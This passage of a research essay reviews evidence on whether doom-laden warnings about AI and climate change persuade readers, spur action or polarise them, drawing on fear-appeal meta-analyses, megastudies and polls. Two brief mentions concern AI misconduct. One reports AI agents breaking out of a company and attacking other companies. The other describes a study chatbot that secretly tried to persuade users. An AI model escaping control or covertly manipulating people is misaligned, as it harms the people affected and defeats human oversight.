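Trippenbach and colleagues give three explanations for the low score, and the one about death is the most damaging to doom books. According to terror management theory, a psychological theory, reminders of death make people so anxious that they cling harder to their existing worldview and to whatever supports their self-esteem. They then play down or reject the message that reminded them. On this account, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets people's attention and then makes most of them dismiss the book. Those who already work on AI safety may be unusual in being able to think about extinction and carry on.

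The paper's own results don't fit this claim well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, but they did better than messages about inequality. The theme of children, which did well, is partly about death too, because focus group members kept bringing up two teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. And when people listened to a whole talk about extinction or read several pages about catastrophe, their opinions moved, on average, towards the warning.

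There is also some doubt about the theory itself. In a project called Many Labs 4, psychologists at 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments, in which Americans who had just thought about their own death defended their country more strongly. The psychologists found no such effect, though supporters of the theory dispute the analysis.

The explanation about exponential growth is more plausible for some warnings than for others. People tend to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to give one grain of rice for the first square and twice as many for each square after that, not realizing that the last square alone requires about 9 quintillion grains. Readers who make the same mistake may find it absurd that AI could go from writing emails to taking over the world in a few years. This could make a scenario like *AI 2027* less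 convincing, because it depends on AI speeding up its own development. It seems less likely to weaken a one-sentence message that doesn't mention speed.

The last explanation is that extinction by AI has no connection with anyone's own life. People remember and care about information more when they can relate it to themselves. Most people know someone who has lost a job, but no one has been killed by a superintelligence. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an awkward example for this explanation, because the authors accept that it affected opinion and policy on nuclear weapons even though it was about the end of civilisation. They answer that millions of viewers still remembered bombed cities, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

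That answer is reasonable, but it undermines the explanation about death. If viewers could face a film about nuclear war because the danger felt real to them, then the thought of death was not what stopped them from facing other warnings. The paper does not test any of the three explanations separately. Researchers could test the first by comparing a message saying that AI could kill everyone with one saying that people could survive but permanently lose control of their future.

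### Making a distant danger feel close

If people can't connect a danger with their own lives, a writer might be able to help them do so. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about themselves in a hypothetical future. The system asks about their circumstances, then writes an opening set in their own life and suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

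One experiment, with 1,007 people, used stories about cuts to American science funding, which began with the participant having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, used stories about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither dealt with dangers from AI. Both experiments randomly assigned people to write a personal story, read a story by an expert on the same subject, or use the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

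In both experiments, writing the personal story made the danger feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. A rise of that size would move an average person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 64 per cent of it. The gap was more than twice as large compared with irrelevant writing.

But people can feel that a danger is closer without changing what they want done about it. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and did not clearly differ from support among people who had written about something irrelevant. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the issue is less politically divisive. They also asked different, more detailed questions about satellites, which may explain part of the gap.

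In both experiments, as at Harvard, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. This makes it more likely that the Harvard pattern was real, and it suggests that a doom book will have the most effect on readers who have never thought about its subject, though they are probably also the least likely to buy it.

In another experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), people read letters about climate change that an AI system had written in the voice of someone living in the future. The letters made people more emotional but no more willing to act. Making the writer the reader's own future child made little difference. The researchers cautiously suggested that showing a good and a bad future in the same letter may have made the good one seem less achievable.

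### Whether the change lasts

Kestin and Soares, Hou and colleagues, and Hoes and Gilardi all questioned people in the same session as the talk or the reading, and none questioned them again a month later. Other research on persuasion has found both short-lived and lasting effects. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied where campaign advertisements ran on Texas television and found that the advertisements had a strong effect on voters that soon faded. But Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with an AI system about a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20 per cent, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

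In the Harvard survey, people who had read a great deal about existential risk gave roughly the same estimates before the talk as people who had read very little. If hearing the arguments raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points and the increase lasts, the well-read group should have started out higher. The effect may wear off, or people who keep reading may come across good objections. It may also be that newcomers go to a talk with that title only if they are already worried.

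Experiments also make people pay attention. Hou and colleagues paid their readers and tested them on each article, whereas most people who come across a warning glance at a headline. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although it is about political opinions rather than AI risk. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade people moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of everyday use of a chatbot that secretly tried to persuade them moved their views by 0.034, about a tenth as much, apparently because ordinary use offers few openings for political persuasion.

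A book about AI risk is closer to the single conversation, because its readers have chosen to spend hours on the subject, so it may have a large effect on a small number of people. News coverage is probably more like the everyday chatbot.

### What the polls show

A large effect on a small number of people would not show up in a national poll. If 300,000 American adults read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a third of them became worried as a result, that would be 100,000 people out of roughly 270 million, or about 0.04 per cent. A typical poll has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is far larger.

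Polls show no sign of a jump in public concern after the book came out. In spring 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 per cent in mid-2025, a few months before publication, although YouGov noted that concern had risen since March of that year. In March 2026, six months after publication, YouGov found that 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the wording was different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

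The summer's hacks came next, and in September Anthropic employees issued public warnings and the executives called for a slowdown. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared in the middle of that month. The 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which is apparently about the same poll. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

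The 46 and 73 per cent figures are not directly comparable. It is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race, and people may be concerned about a possibility they think very unlikely. YouGov's own comparison over time is more reliable. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 to 61 per cent since 2023, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed. Concern has therefore risen, but by less than the headlines suggest and not among all groups.

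The timing suggests that events and warnings from insiders did more than the book, though the events and the warnings came too close together to separate easily. The timing also fits the theory that people respond to dangers they can connect with experience. When Trippenbach and colleagues wrote their paper, nothing like an AI takeover had ever begun. By September 2026, people had read about AI agents breaking out of a company and attacking other companies.

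The paper's claim that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk is therefore out of date, but its ranking may still hold. Nobody seems to have repeated the test since the summer, and worry about jobs has been growing too. In March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported in the summer that worry about job losses was still rising. Even in September, 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, against 33 per cent more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

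Even people who think AI might kill everyone often don't treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the summer's hacks became known. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as one of those issues.

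Most people who worry about AI do not want what Yudkowsky and Soares want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans feared AI models would act by themselves to harm people, but wanted development slowed, not stopped. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent chose slowing down, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Thirty per cent is a large share for a position that sounded extreme a year earlier, but even this group supported only a temporary stop.

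## Whether fear leads people to act or withdraw

People can believe a warning and still do nothing. The experiments on AI mostly measured beliefs, and most of the research on how people act after being frightened concerns health or climate change. That research goes back to at least 1953, when the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students lectures on tooth decay. The most frightening lecture changed the students' habits least. But many later experiments found that more frightening messages were more persuasive.

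### Two ways of dealing with fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain both results with her extended parallel process model, set out in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). According to the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, it is now the most frequently used theory of its kind. In her model, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements.

A reader first considers how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach her. If it seems trivial or unlikely, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If she thinks both are true, she deals with the danger. Otherwise she remains afraid and deals with the fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the author is manipulating her.

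*Managing Fear* applies the model to a campaign that encouraged women with breast problems in rural Bangladesh to go to a local clinic for free cancer screening. A woman who doesn't think she is at risk will ignore the campaign. A woman who is afraid, thinks screening is useful and can get to the clinic will go. A woman who is just as afraid, but thinks screening is useless or can't get there, will try not to think about cancer.

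Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* describes a war that could start at any time and would be over in 72 minutes. She offers no remedy, so Witte's model predicts that many readers will become frightened and then put the book out of their minds or decide that it exaggerates. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is at least as frightening, but it proposes a treaty. Readers who accept its argument should agree that an enforced treaty would work, because it would keep superintelligence from being built. They may still doubt that they can help bring one about. The model predicts that a reader who thinks her letter to a politician might help will write it, while one who thinks governments will never agree will react like Jacobsen's readers.

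Frightened readers may neither act nor withdraw. In *Yes, I’ve read it. Yes, I’m afraid*, Woulfe (2019) reviewed *The Uninhabitable Earth* after the original article had changed how she pictured her son's future. She complained that it wasn't enough to fill readers with fear and leave them there, and she asked the author to tell her what to do. She didn't deny the danger or drop the subject.

The model also doesn't specify how much efficacy is enough for fear to lead people to act. A supporter can therefore explain either result afterward, by saying that readers must have felt able to act if a frightening message worked and helpless if it failed. To test the model, researchers have to vary the remedy or measure what people believe about it.

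### What the fear-appeal experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the message recommended by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 61 per cent of the comparison group. If 10 people in 100 would have acted anyway, an effect of this size would raise the number to about 16. (This assumes that willingness to act follows a bell curve, and that people act once it passes some threshold.)

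Messages worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action would work or that people could carry it out. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the claim that frightening messages without such a statement backfire, which is close to what critics of doom books say, and found no support for it. Those messages were less effective but not counterproductive, and the researchers identified no other circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no support for the idea, suggested by the tooth decay lectures, that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones.

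Of the 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned death. The Seismic Foundation's researchers used terror management theory to explain why warnings of extinction do badly. The theory makes three predictions about messages that mention death, one of which is that they will be less effective when they ask people to give up something that supports their self-esteem. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for any of the three.

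A message can increase action on average and still make some people withdraw. If it persuades 9 people in 100 to act and puts off 3 who would otherwise have acted, the total still rises by 6. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), an earlier review by Witte and Mike Allen, found that frightening messages led both to protective action and to defensive reactions such as avoidance. The defensive reactions were strongest when a message was very frightening but gave people little confidence that they could do anything effective about the threat. So some people do seem to take Witte's second path, but fewer than the critics of doom would expect.

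These studies also provide little evidence about fear itself, because only 71 of the 248 measured how afraid people were. Measurements of behaviour can be rare too. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured what people did, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

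### Why a treaty is not like a vaccine

A vaccine protects the person who gets it even if her neighbours refuse, but a letter asking for a treaty on AI helps her only if many other people also demand one and governments then agree and keep their word. She also does all the work of writing the letter but shares any benefit with eight billion people. Whether she writes it may therefore depend less on believing that she can than on believing that others will do the same.

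*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) provides some evidence that results from health campaigns don't apply to other topics. It combined 158 comparisons, about 80 per cent of them on health, and looked only at intentions and behaviour. The average effect was 0.31, about the same as in the 2015 review, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since most of the studies came from that review and Albarracín worked on both. The last column of the table shows each topic's effect, converted in the same way as before.

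| Topic of the message | Comparisons | Effect in standard deviations | People in 100 who act, if 10 would have anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16 | 0.55 | 23 |
| Vaccines, other diseases, weight | 30 | 0.52 | 22 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 33 | 0.32 | 17 |
| Smoking | 29 | 0.27 | 16 |
| Driving | 6 | 0.13 | 12 |
| Dental hygiene | 11 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Environment or society | 11 | 0.06 | 11 |

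Frightening messages about the environment had almost no effect. Messages about brushing teeth and driving more slowly did little better, even though people can do those things themselves, so the inability of any individual to stop climate change may not be the reason. Perhaps people respond most when they are frightened of a disease and can take one definite step against it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear worked better for things people do once than for things they have to keep doing. Fear may therefore do more to get people to sign a petition than to keep them campaigning for a treaty, which could take decades.

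Bigsby and Albarracín also analyzed the two kinds of efficacy separately. Messages that told people the response would work had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it would. Telling people that they could carry it out made no clear difference. This fits poorly with Witte's model, which requires both, but only one experiment in their collection varied the two separately, so the result rests mostly on comparisons between studies.

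In 17 comparisons, the frightening message itself cast doubt on the remedy, and the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. This doesn't show that doom books are harmless when they are pessimistic about every solution, because at least one of the messages was much milder. It only warned that people can catch HIV even if they use a condom, whereas a doom book may tell readers that society will collapse whatever they do.

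### Eleven messages in 63 countries

The experiment that comes closest to testing a doom book seems to have used wording from one. For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. They chose the messages from 36 that experts had proposed. One message, contributed by two psychologists in what the paper calls a "doom and gloom" style, told readers that if they worried mainly about polar bears, melting glaciers and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Apart from the polar bears and glaciers, this is nearly identical to the opening of Wallace-Wells's *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2019), as Penguin's extract shows. The message then described, with pictures, threats that it called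 closer at hand and more catastrophic. Before and after reading, people rated how anxious, helpless, hopeful or guilty they felt about climate change.

Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and nine climate policies. They also said whether they would post a tip on social media about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions. Finally, they could do a dull task to have up to eight real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and they had to mark every one with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each completed page.

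The doom text increased willingness to share the tip by 12.1 per cent compared with the Dickens passage, more than any other message. None of the 11 messages, including the doom text, raised belief in climate change by more than 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because the average was already 85.7, and none clearly lowered it. The doom text didn't lower average support for climate policies, but it did lower support among people who started out doubtful about climate change.

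But people who had read it planted fewer trees. Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that both sides of the argument about doom were partly right, since gloom encouraged an easy action and discouraged one that took effort. They suggest that planting a tree may feel futile when the danger seems insurmountable.

There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. Three other messages also reduced tree planting, including two that weren't meant to frighten anyone. One was a friendly appeal to work together, and the other asked people to write to a child about what they were doing for the planet. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest, and the tree-planting task always came last in a survey that people expected to take about 15 minutes, so many may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for the time each message took, they found that five other messages increased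 planting, though some messages still reduced it.

The doom text also made people much keener to share advice on cutting emissions, even small remedies such as eating less meat. This would be odd if the text had left them feeling helpless. But people may share alarming news partly to relieve their own anxiety, and the experiment can't rule this out.

In a linked experiment, some of the same researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict how the messages would affect Americans. The academics predicted changes in beliefs and policy support better, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. This result supports Gavin Schmidt, who doubted during the dispute over Wallace-Wells's article that anyone knew what effect their own communication had.

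### Seventeen messages about joining in

Planting a tree is an individual act, whereas most doom books call for political change. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, measured political and other collective action. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or to a video about tying knots. Participants could then sign a petition, write to their representative, subscribe to a climate group's newsletter or give money to an environmental organisation. They could also commit to other steps, such as joining a march or leaving a bank that finances fossil fuels. The researchers delivered the letters.

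The most effective message overall described how the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, helped bring about a major climate law, and said that taking part makes people happier and gives them friends. It raised public advocacy, such as sharing information and attending marches, by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. In follow-up studies, the two halves of the message worked better together than either did alone, though most of the effect seemed to come from people's belief that collective action can succeed.

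One of the other messages came close to what Witte would recommend. It warned of stronger hurricanes, droughts and heat waves that would hurt the poor most, and then offered solutions. It was less effective than the Sunrise message. Goldwert and colleagues suggest that a belief in collective action works better with pleasant emotions than with unpleasant ones.

But several of the best messages were fairly alarming. One said that pollution was spoiling America's sacred landscapes and that people had to fight it "before it is too late". It did about as well as the Sunrise message and was the best at getting people to donate. Another corrected people who underestimated how much climate change would cost their own households, then asked how they might get involved. The best message for getting people to write to their representative presented climate change as a threat to the American way of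 life. In the comparison group, 41 per cent wrote a letter, and the reported effect implies that about 47 per cent did after this message. The 17 messages differed in much besides how frightening they were, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fear.

Two weeks later, the researchers contacted everyone again. Only a quarter replied, and the researchers detected no differences between the groups. With about 450 people left in each group, the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect. By a rough calculation, though, it would probably have detected the Sunrise message's original effect on public advocacy if it had lasted in full.

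### When hope lowers the urge to act

The Sunrise message succeeded, but good news doesn't always make people act. In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding gave some people an optimistic message about progress in slowing carbon emissions and others a pessimistic one. The researchers thought the optimistic message might make people feel more able to help, but it didn't. It made climate change seem less risky and less distressing, and people who read it were less motivated to reduce emissions than those who read the pessimistic message.

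In Witte's terms, the optimistic message lowered the threat without raising efficacy. Someone who hears only that emissions are levelling off may reasonably conclude that others have the problem under control. The hope in the Sunrise message came from the fact that ordinary people had changed a law by organising and could do so again. Hannah Ritchie's *Not the End of the World* contains both kinds of hope. A reader who remembers that emissions per person have peaked, but not that progress depends on further work, may do less than before.

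Other cheerful messages had no effect. In the American megastudy, a message about the side benefits of climate policy, such as jobs and cleaner air, did no better than the video about knots. Making people feel guilty about their country's past emissions didn't help either.

### Letters from 2050

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, 1,654 American parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which the world had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger or of their own child as an adult, and others read a dry policy report.

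Compared with the report, the stranger's letters raised empathy for people in 2050 by 0.63 points and the child's by 0.54, but support for climate policies was almost exactly the same. The researchers also gave each participant a 50-cent bonus, which the participant could donate to a tree-planting charity. The share who donated was 3 or 4 percentage points higher with the letters, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

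The comparison was not perfectly fair because the researchers analysed only people who had opened both futures, which left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. Parents who gave up on the letters were probably less interested in the subject, so leaving them out should have made the letters look more persuasive than they were. Policy support still did not increase, so the result is fairly convincing.

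The experiment is weaker evidence about fear, because the report described the same bad future as the letters, and parents who read the letters were no more afraid of climate change than the others. It therefore tested whether a moving story is more effective than a plain account of the same facts. The results give little support to the hope that vivid writing alone will turn concern into action.

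The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. In all three groups, parents who thought the bad future was likely supported climate policies more, and so did parents who thought the good one was likely. This fits Witte's model, in which people need to believe both that the danger is real and that they can avoid it before they act. More frightened parents also tended to support the policies more. These are only correlations, and people who already favour climate policy may be more afraid because they have read more about the subject.

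Letters about the future had some effect when people wrote them themselves. In the 63-country experiment, writing to a child raised policy support more than any other message did, though the increase was only 2.6 points out of 100. In the cyberattack experiment with *The As-If Machine*, people who helped to write a story about their own future changed their views more than people who read an expert's story. Readers of doom books usually take no part in the writing, however vividly the books describe the future.

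### What is left of the paralysis charge

Only the tree-planting result suggests that people do less about the danger after reading a bleak text than after reading something unrelated, and it may reflect tiredness as much as despair. The same text made people keener to share advice, and across hundreds of health experiments, frightening messages without a remedy still did some good on average. Michael Mann and Jennifer Francis were probably wrong if they meant that frightening articles generally make readers do less than they otherwise would.

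A more modest version of their complaint has better support. Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they included assurance that the recommended response would work. The most effective message overall in the American megastudy also described something others had achieved by acting together. An author who spends 300 pages on the threat and ten on what to do about it is therefore probably giving up much of the effect the book could have had. Adding a remedy that readers don't believe will work may not help much, which is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares because even sympathetic reviewers doubted that governments would agree to their treaty.

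These experiments don't show how people react when they conclude that disaster is certain, because almost every message tested left room for action. Jem Bendell told his readers that collapse was inevitable, so they may not have reacted the way smokers do to a picture of a diseased lung.

### From a short text to a whole book

The messages in both megastudies took about five minutes. A book takes hours, so readers have more time to become frightened, but also more time to calm down, argue with the author and look for something to do. They can also act weeks later, when the fear has worn off, whereas the tree-planting task came at the end of a survey.

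Research on fiction provides a little evidence about longer texts. In 2018, the literary scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 Americans who had read climate fiction, including novels. They tended to be more liberal and more concerned about climate change than other Americans, and many described intensely negative feelings about what they had read. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the reading changed what they did. Two years later, he and his colleagues ran an experiment in which people read short stories about climate change. The stories shifted readers' beliefs slightly, but the effect was no longer detectable a month later.

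Repeated contact may do more. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* describes a trial in which an app sent people moral arguments for climate action. They recorded civic and political actions, such as discussing climate change or joining a campaign, at a rate 34 per cent higher than the comparison group. The difference was modest in practice, since they did at least one of these things on 18 of the 56 days, against 16 for the comparison group. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* (Castiglione, Brick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a six-week course increased activism among 31 Dutch university students, though the group was too small for a firm conclusion. Neither study used fear as its main method, so they suggest only that several weeks of attention can change what people do, and perhaps that a book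 could too.

Short experiments may also miss the most obvious form of avoidance, which is to stop reading. People can put down a book that upsets them, but someone in a paid study has a reason to read to the end, and researchers often exclude those who don't. In the study of letters from the future, nearly a third of the parents who had passed the attention checks didn't open both futures, so they were left out of the main results. Some may have been bored and others upset. To test whether a doom book drives readers away, researchers would have to give it to people at random and count everyone, including those who stopped after the first chapter.

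## Whether catastrophic warnings divide people politically

Frightening messages may put off one part of the public even if they do some good on average. This matters to anyone who wants a law or treaty, because a measure only one party supports may not survive the next change of government.

The claim that warnings polarise people can mean three things. The first is that warnings backfire, so that sceptics who read them believe in the danger less than before. The second is that the two sides move further apart, which can happen even when a warning persuades both. If believers rate a danger at 80 out of 100 and sceptics at 30, and a book raises these ratings to 88 and 33, the gap grows from 50 points to 55. The third is that the issue has become a mark of party identity, so that people take their opinion of the danger from their party.

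An experiment can detect within minutes whether a warning backfires or widens the gap between political groups. But a view usually takes years to become a sign of political identity, so the evidence for that comes mostly from polls and history.

### "Apocalypse Soon?"

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's much-cited 2011 paper "Apocalypse Soon?" reported that dire warnings about climate change can backfire. They reasoned that many people need to believe in a just world, where people get what they deserve. This belief conflicts with the warning that climate change will hurt children who did nothing to cause it. Someone with a strong belief in a just world may find it easier to doubt the science than to give up that belief.

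The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In one, 97 Berkeley undergraduates rated statements that measured their belief in a just world, such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice", and then read an article on global warming. Every version began with the same facts, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those with the same strong belief who read about solutions became less sceptical.

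The other experiment tried to change the belief itself. Half of 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail". The rest got sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail", according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. The volunteers then watched a video of children in danger from global warming. Those who unscrambled the hopeful sentences were more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions.

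These results are weaker than their fame suggests. The undergraduates read either a dire ending or a hopeful one, so the difference between the groups may come as much from the dire ending's lack of solutions as from the fear it caused. In the other experiment, all the volunteers watched the same video, so the experiment can't show that a milder one would have done better. The samples were also small. With 45 people in two groups, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of fear appeals. Small studies that do find an effect often overestimate its size.

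Belief in a just world is also distinct from party affiliation. Leka and Furnham (2024), in *Correlates of climate change skepticism*, measured both just-world belief and political ideology in 502 European adults, and ideology was the most consistent predictor of scepticism. "Apocalypse Soon?" therefore provides little evidence on whether catastrophic warnings divide the left from the right, even if its results are correct.

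Willer and Feinberg came to doubt their own results. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, called the original studies underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many. They do not seem to have published the results of the new study under that title.

Both men then worked on a larger project, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). It began with five replications of three well-known strategies, involving 3,216 people, which found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. It then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental groups. The effects varied little between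 the parties. In Reinhart and Pobis's *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (2026), Voelkel compares such messages to a session of physical therapy, which shows what would have to change but doesn't fix the problem permanently.

This doesn't rule out that dire messages put off people who believe in a just world, since such people vote for both parties. But the 2011 result still lacks clear confirmation, and a study of this size should have found larger differences if a few paragraphs could easily drive Republicans away.

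Evidence for a related idea is also weak. In 2010 Irina Feygina and colleagues reported that people who see their society as fair are more likely to deny environmental problems, and that the difference disappears if a message presents protecting the environment as patriotic. A later replication was published as *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*. In the other 2026 megastudy, a patriotic message was the most effective at getting Americans to write to their representatives, so such messages may work, but perhaps not for the reason Feygina and colleagues gave.

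### Sceptics and conservatives around the world

The best evidence of a backfire comes from the 63-country experiment, in which Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the "doom and gloom" text lowered support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change. Norwegian SciTech News' *Gloom and doom warnings about climate change do not work* makes the stronger claim that scare tactics reinforced sceptics' negative attitudes. It also reports that 86 per cent of participants believed climate change poses a threat, so the sceptics were probably a small minority. The researchers compared 11 messages on several outcomes, and with so many comparisons some groups will move the wrong way by chance. Still, this study is much larger than "Apocalypse Soon?", and its result should worry authors who hope to convert doubters.

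Most conservatives in the study weren't sceptics, so "sceptics" here doesn't mean "conservatives". Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, divided participants from 60 of the countries into a more liberal and a more conservative half. The table gives the averages for people who had read no climate message.

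| Average in the comparison group | More liberal half | More conservative half |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | 80.7 | 74.2 |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| Trees planted (0–8) | 5.02 | 5.09 |

The two halves' beliefs differed by only a few points, and they did almost the same amount of work to have trees planted. A text could therefore alienate committed sceptics without alienating conservatives in general.

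Three messages raised both belief and policy support across the political spectrum. One described successful collective action, and the other two asked people to write a letter, either to a child or from their future self. The doom text was not one of the three, so an author who wants to reach both sides seems to have better options than doom, though this doesn't show that doom alienates conservatives.

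Nationality can also matter. Every message made Norwegians less willing to share a climate tip on social media, though the same messages made people more willing to do so in the world as a whole. The American arguments about doom may not apply to readers elsewhere.

### Adding the word "crisis"

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) used a much milder warning. In the summer of 2023, researchers showed 10,527 people one of three statements. The first was that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second added that 88 per cent agree that it "constitutes a crisis". The third, used for comparison, was that 97 per cent of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

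The plain statement corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It increased their worry by only about 0.05 and had no clear effect on whether they wanted society to do more. Adding "crisis" made no difference to worry, support for action or even the belief that climate change is a crisis.

The word "crisis" didn't seem to drive people away either. In all, 267 people left the survey immediately after seeing the plain statement, compared with 296 after seeing the word "crisis" and 368 after reading about dentists. Right-leaning people corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than left-leaning people did, mainly because their initial estimates were further from the truth.

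But the researchers compared left and right only on what people thought scientists believe. They didn't test whether "crisis" made conservatives less worried or less willing to act. Most participants were city dwellers with degrees, recruited mainly through social media and mailing lists, so the sample probably included few committed opponents of climate policy. People had also guessed beforehand that about 84 per cent of scientists saw a crisis, so they learned little from the true figure of 88 per cent. The study shows that one alarming word does little good or harm, but it doesn't show what a 300-page book about the crisis would do.

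### Party leaders and climate opinion

The history of American opinion on climate change suggests that the tone of books was at most a minor cause of the partisan split. Bill McKibben's *The End of Nature*, an early and very gloomy book on global warming for general readers, came out in 1989. Three years later a Republican president, George H.W. Bush, signed the UN climate convention, and the Senate approved it.

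Democratic and Republican voters moved apart on climate change after their leaders did. In late 1997 Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for what became the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement to cut emissions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that Democrats had moved towards the administration's position while Republicans had moved away from it. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap later compared ten years of Gallup polls. In 2001, 60 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010, seven years before Wallace-Wells published his article, the figures were 70 and 29 per cent, so the gap had grown from 11 points to 41.

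Interest groups also campaigned on the issue, partly through their own books. Peter Jacques, Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 English-language books published from 1972 to 2005 that played down environmental problems, and found that more than 92 per cent had links to conservative think tanks.

In experiments, Leaf Van Boven and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans to judge climate policies and varied which party they said had proposed them. Both groups liked a policy more when it was attributed to their own party. One would expect such reactions once an issue has become a sign of party identity, and they don't depend on how frightening the writing about it is.

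Whether a warning divides people politically may depend more on who gives it than on how alarming it is. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, presented *An Inconvenient Truth* as a film and a book in 2006. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Democratic politicians appeared in news about climate change much more often than Republicans who denied climate change. They argue that Republican voters turned sceptical largely in reaction to those Democrats. If they are right, a calm book by Gore could have divided the parties more than an alarming one by somebody with no party ties.

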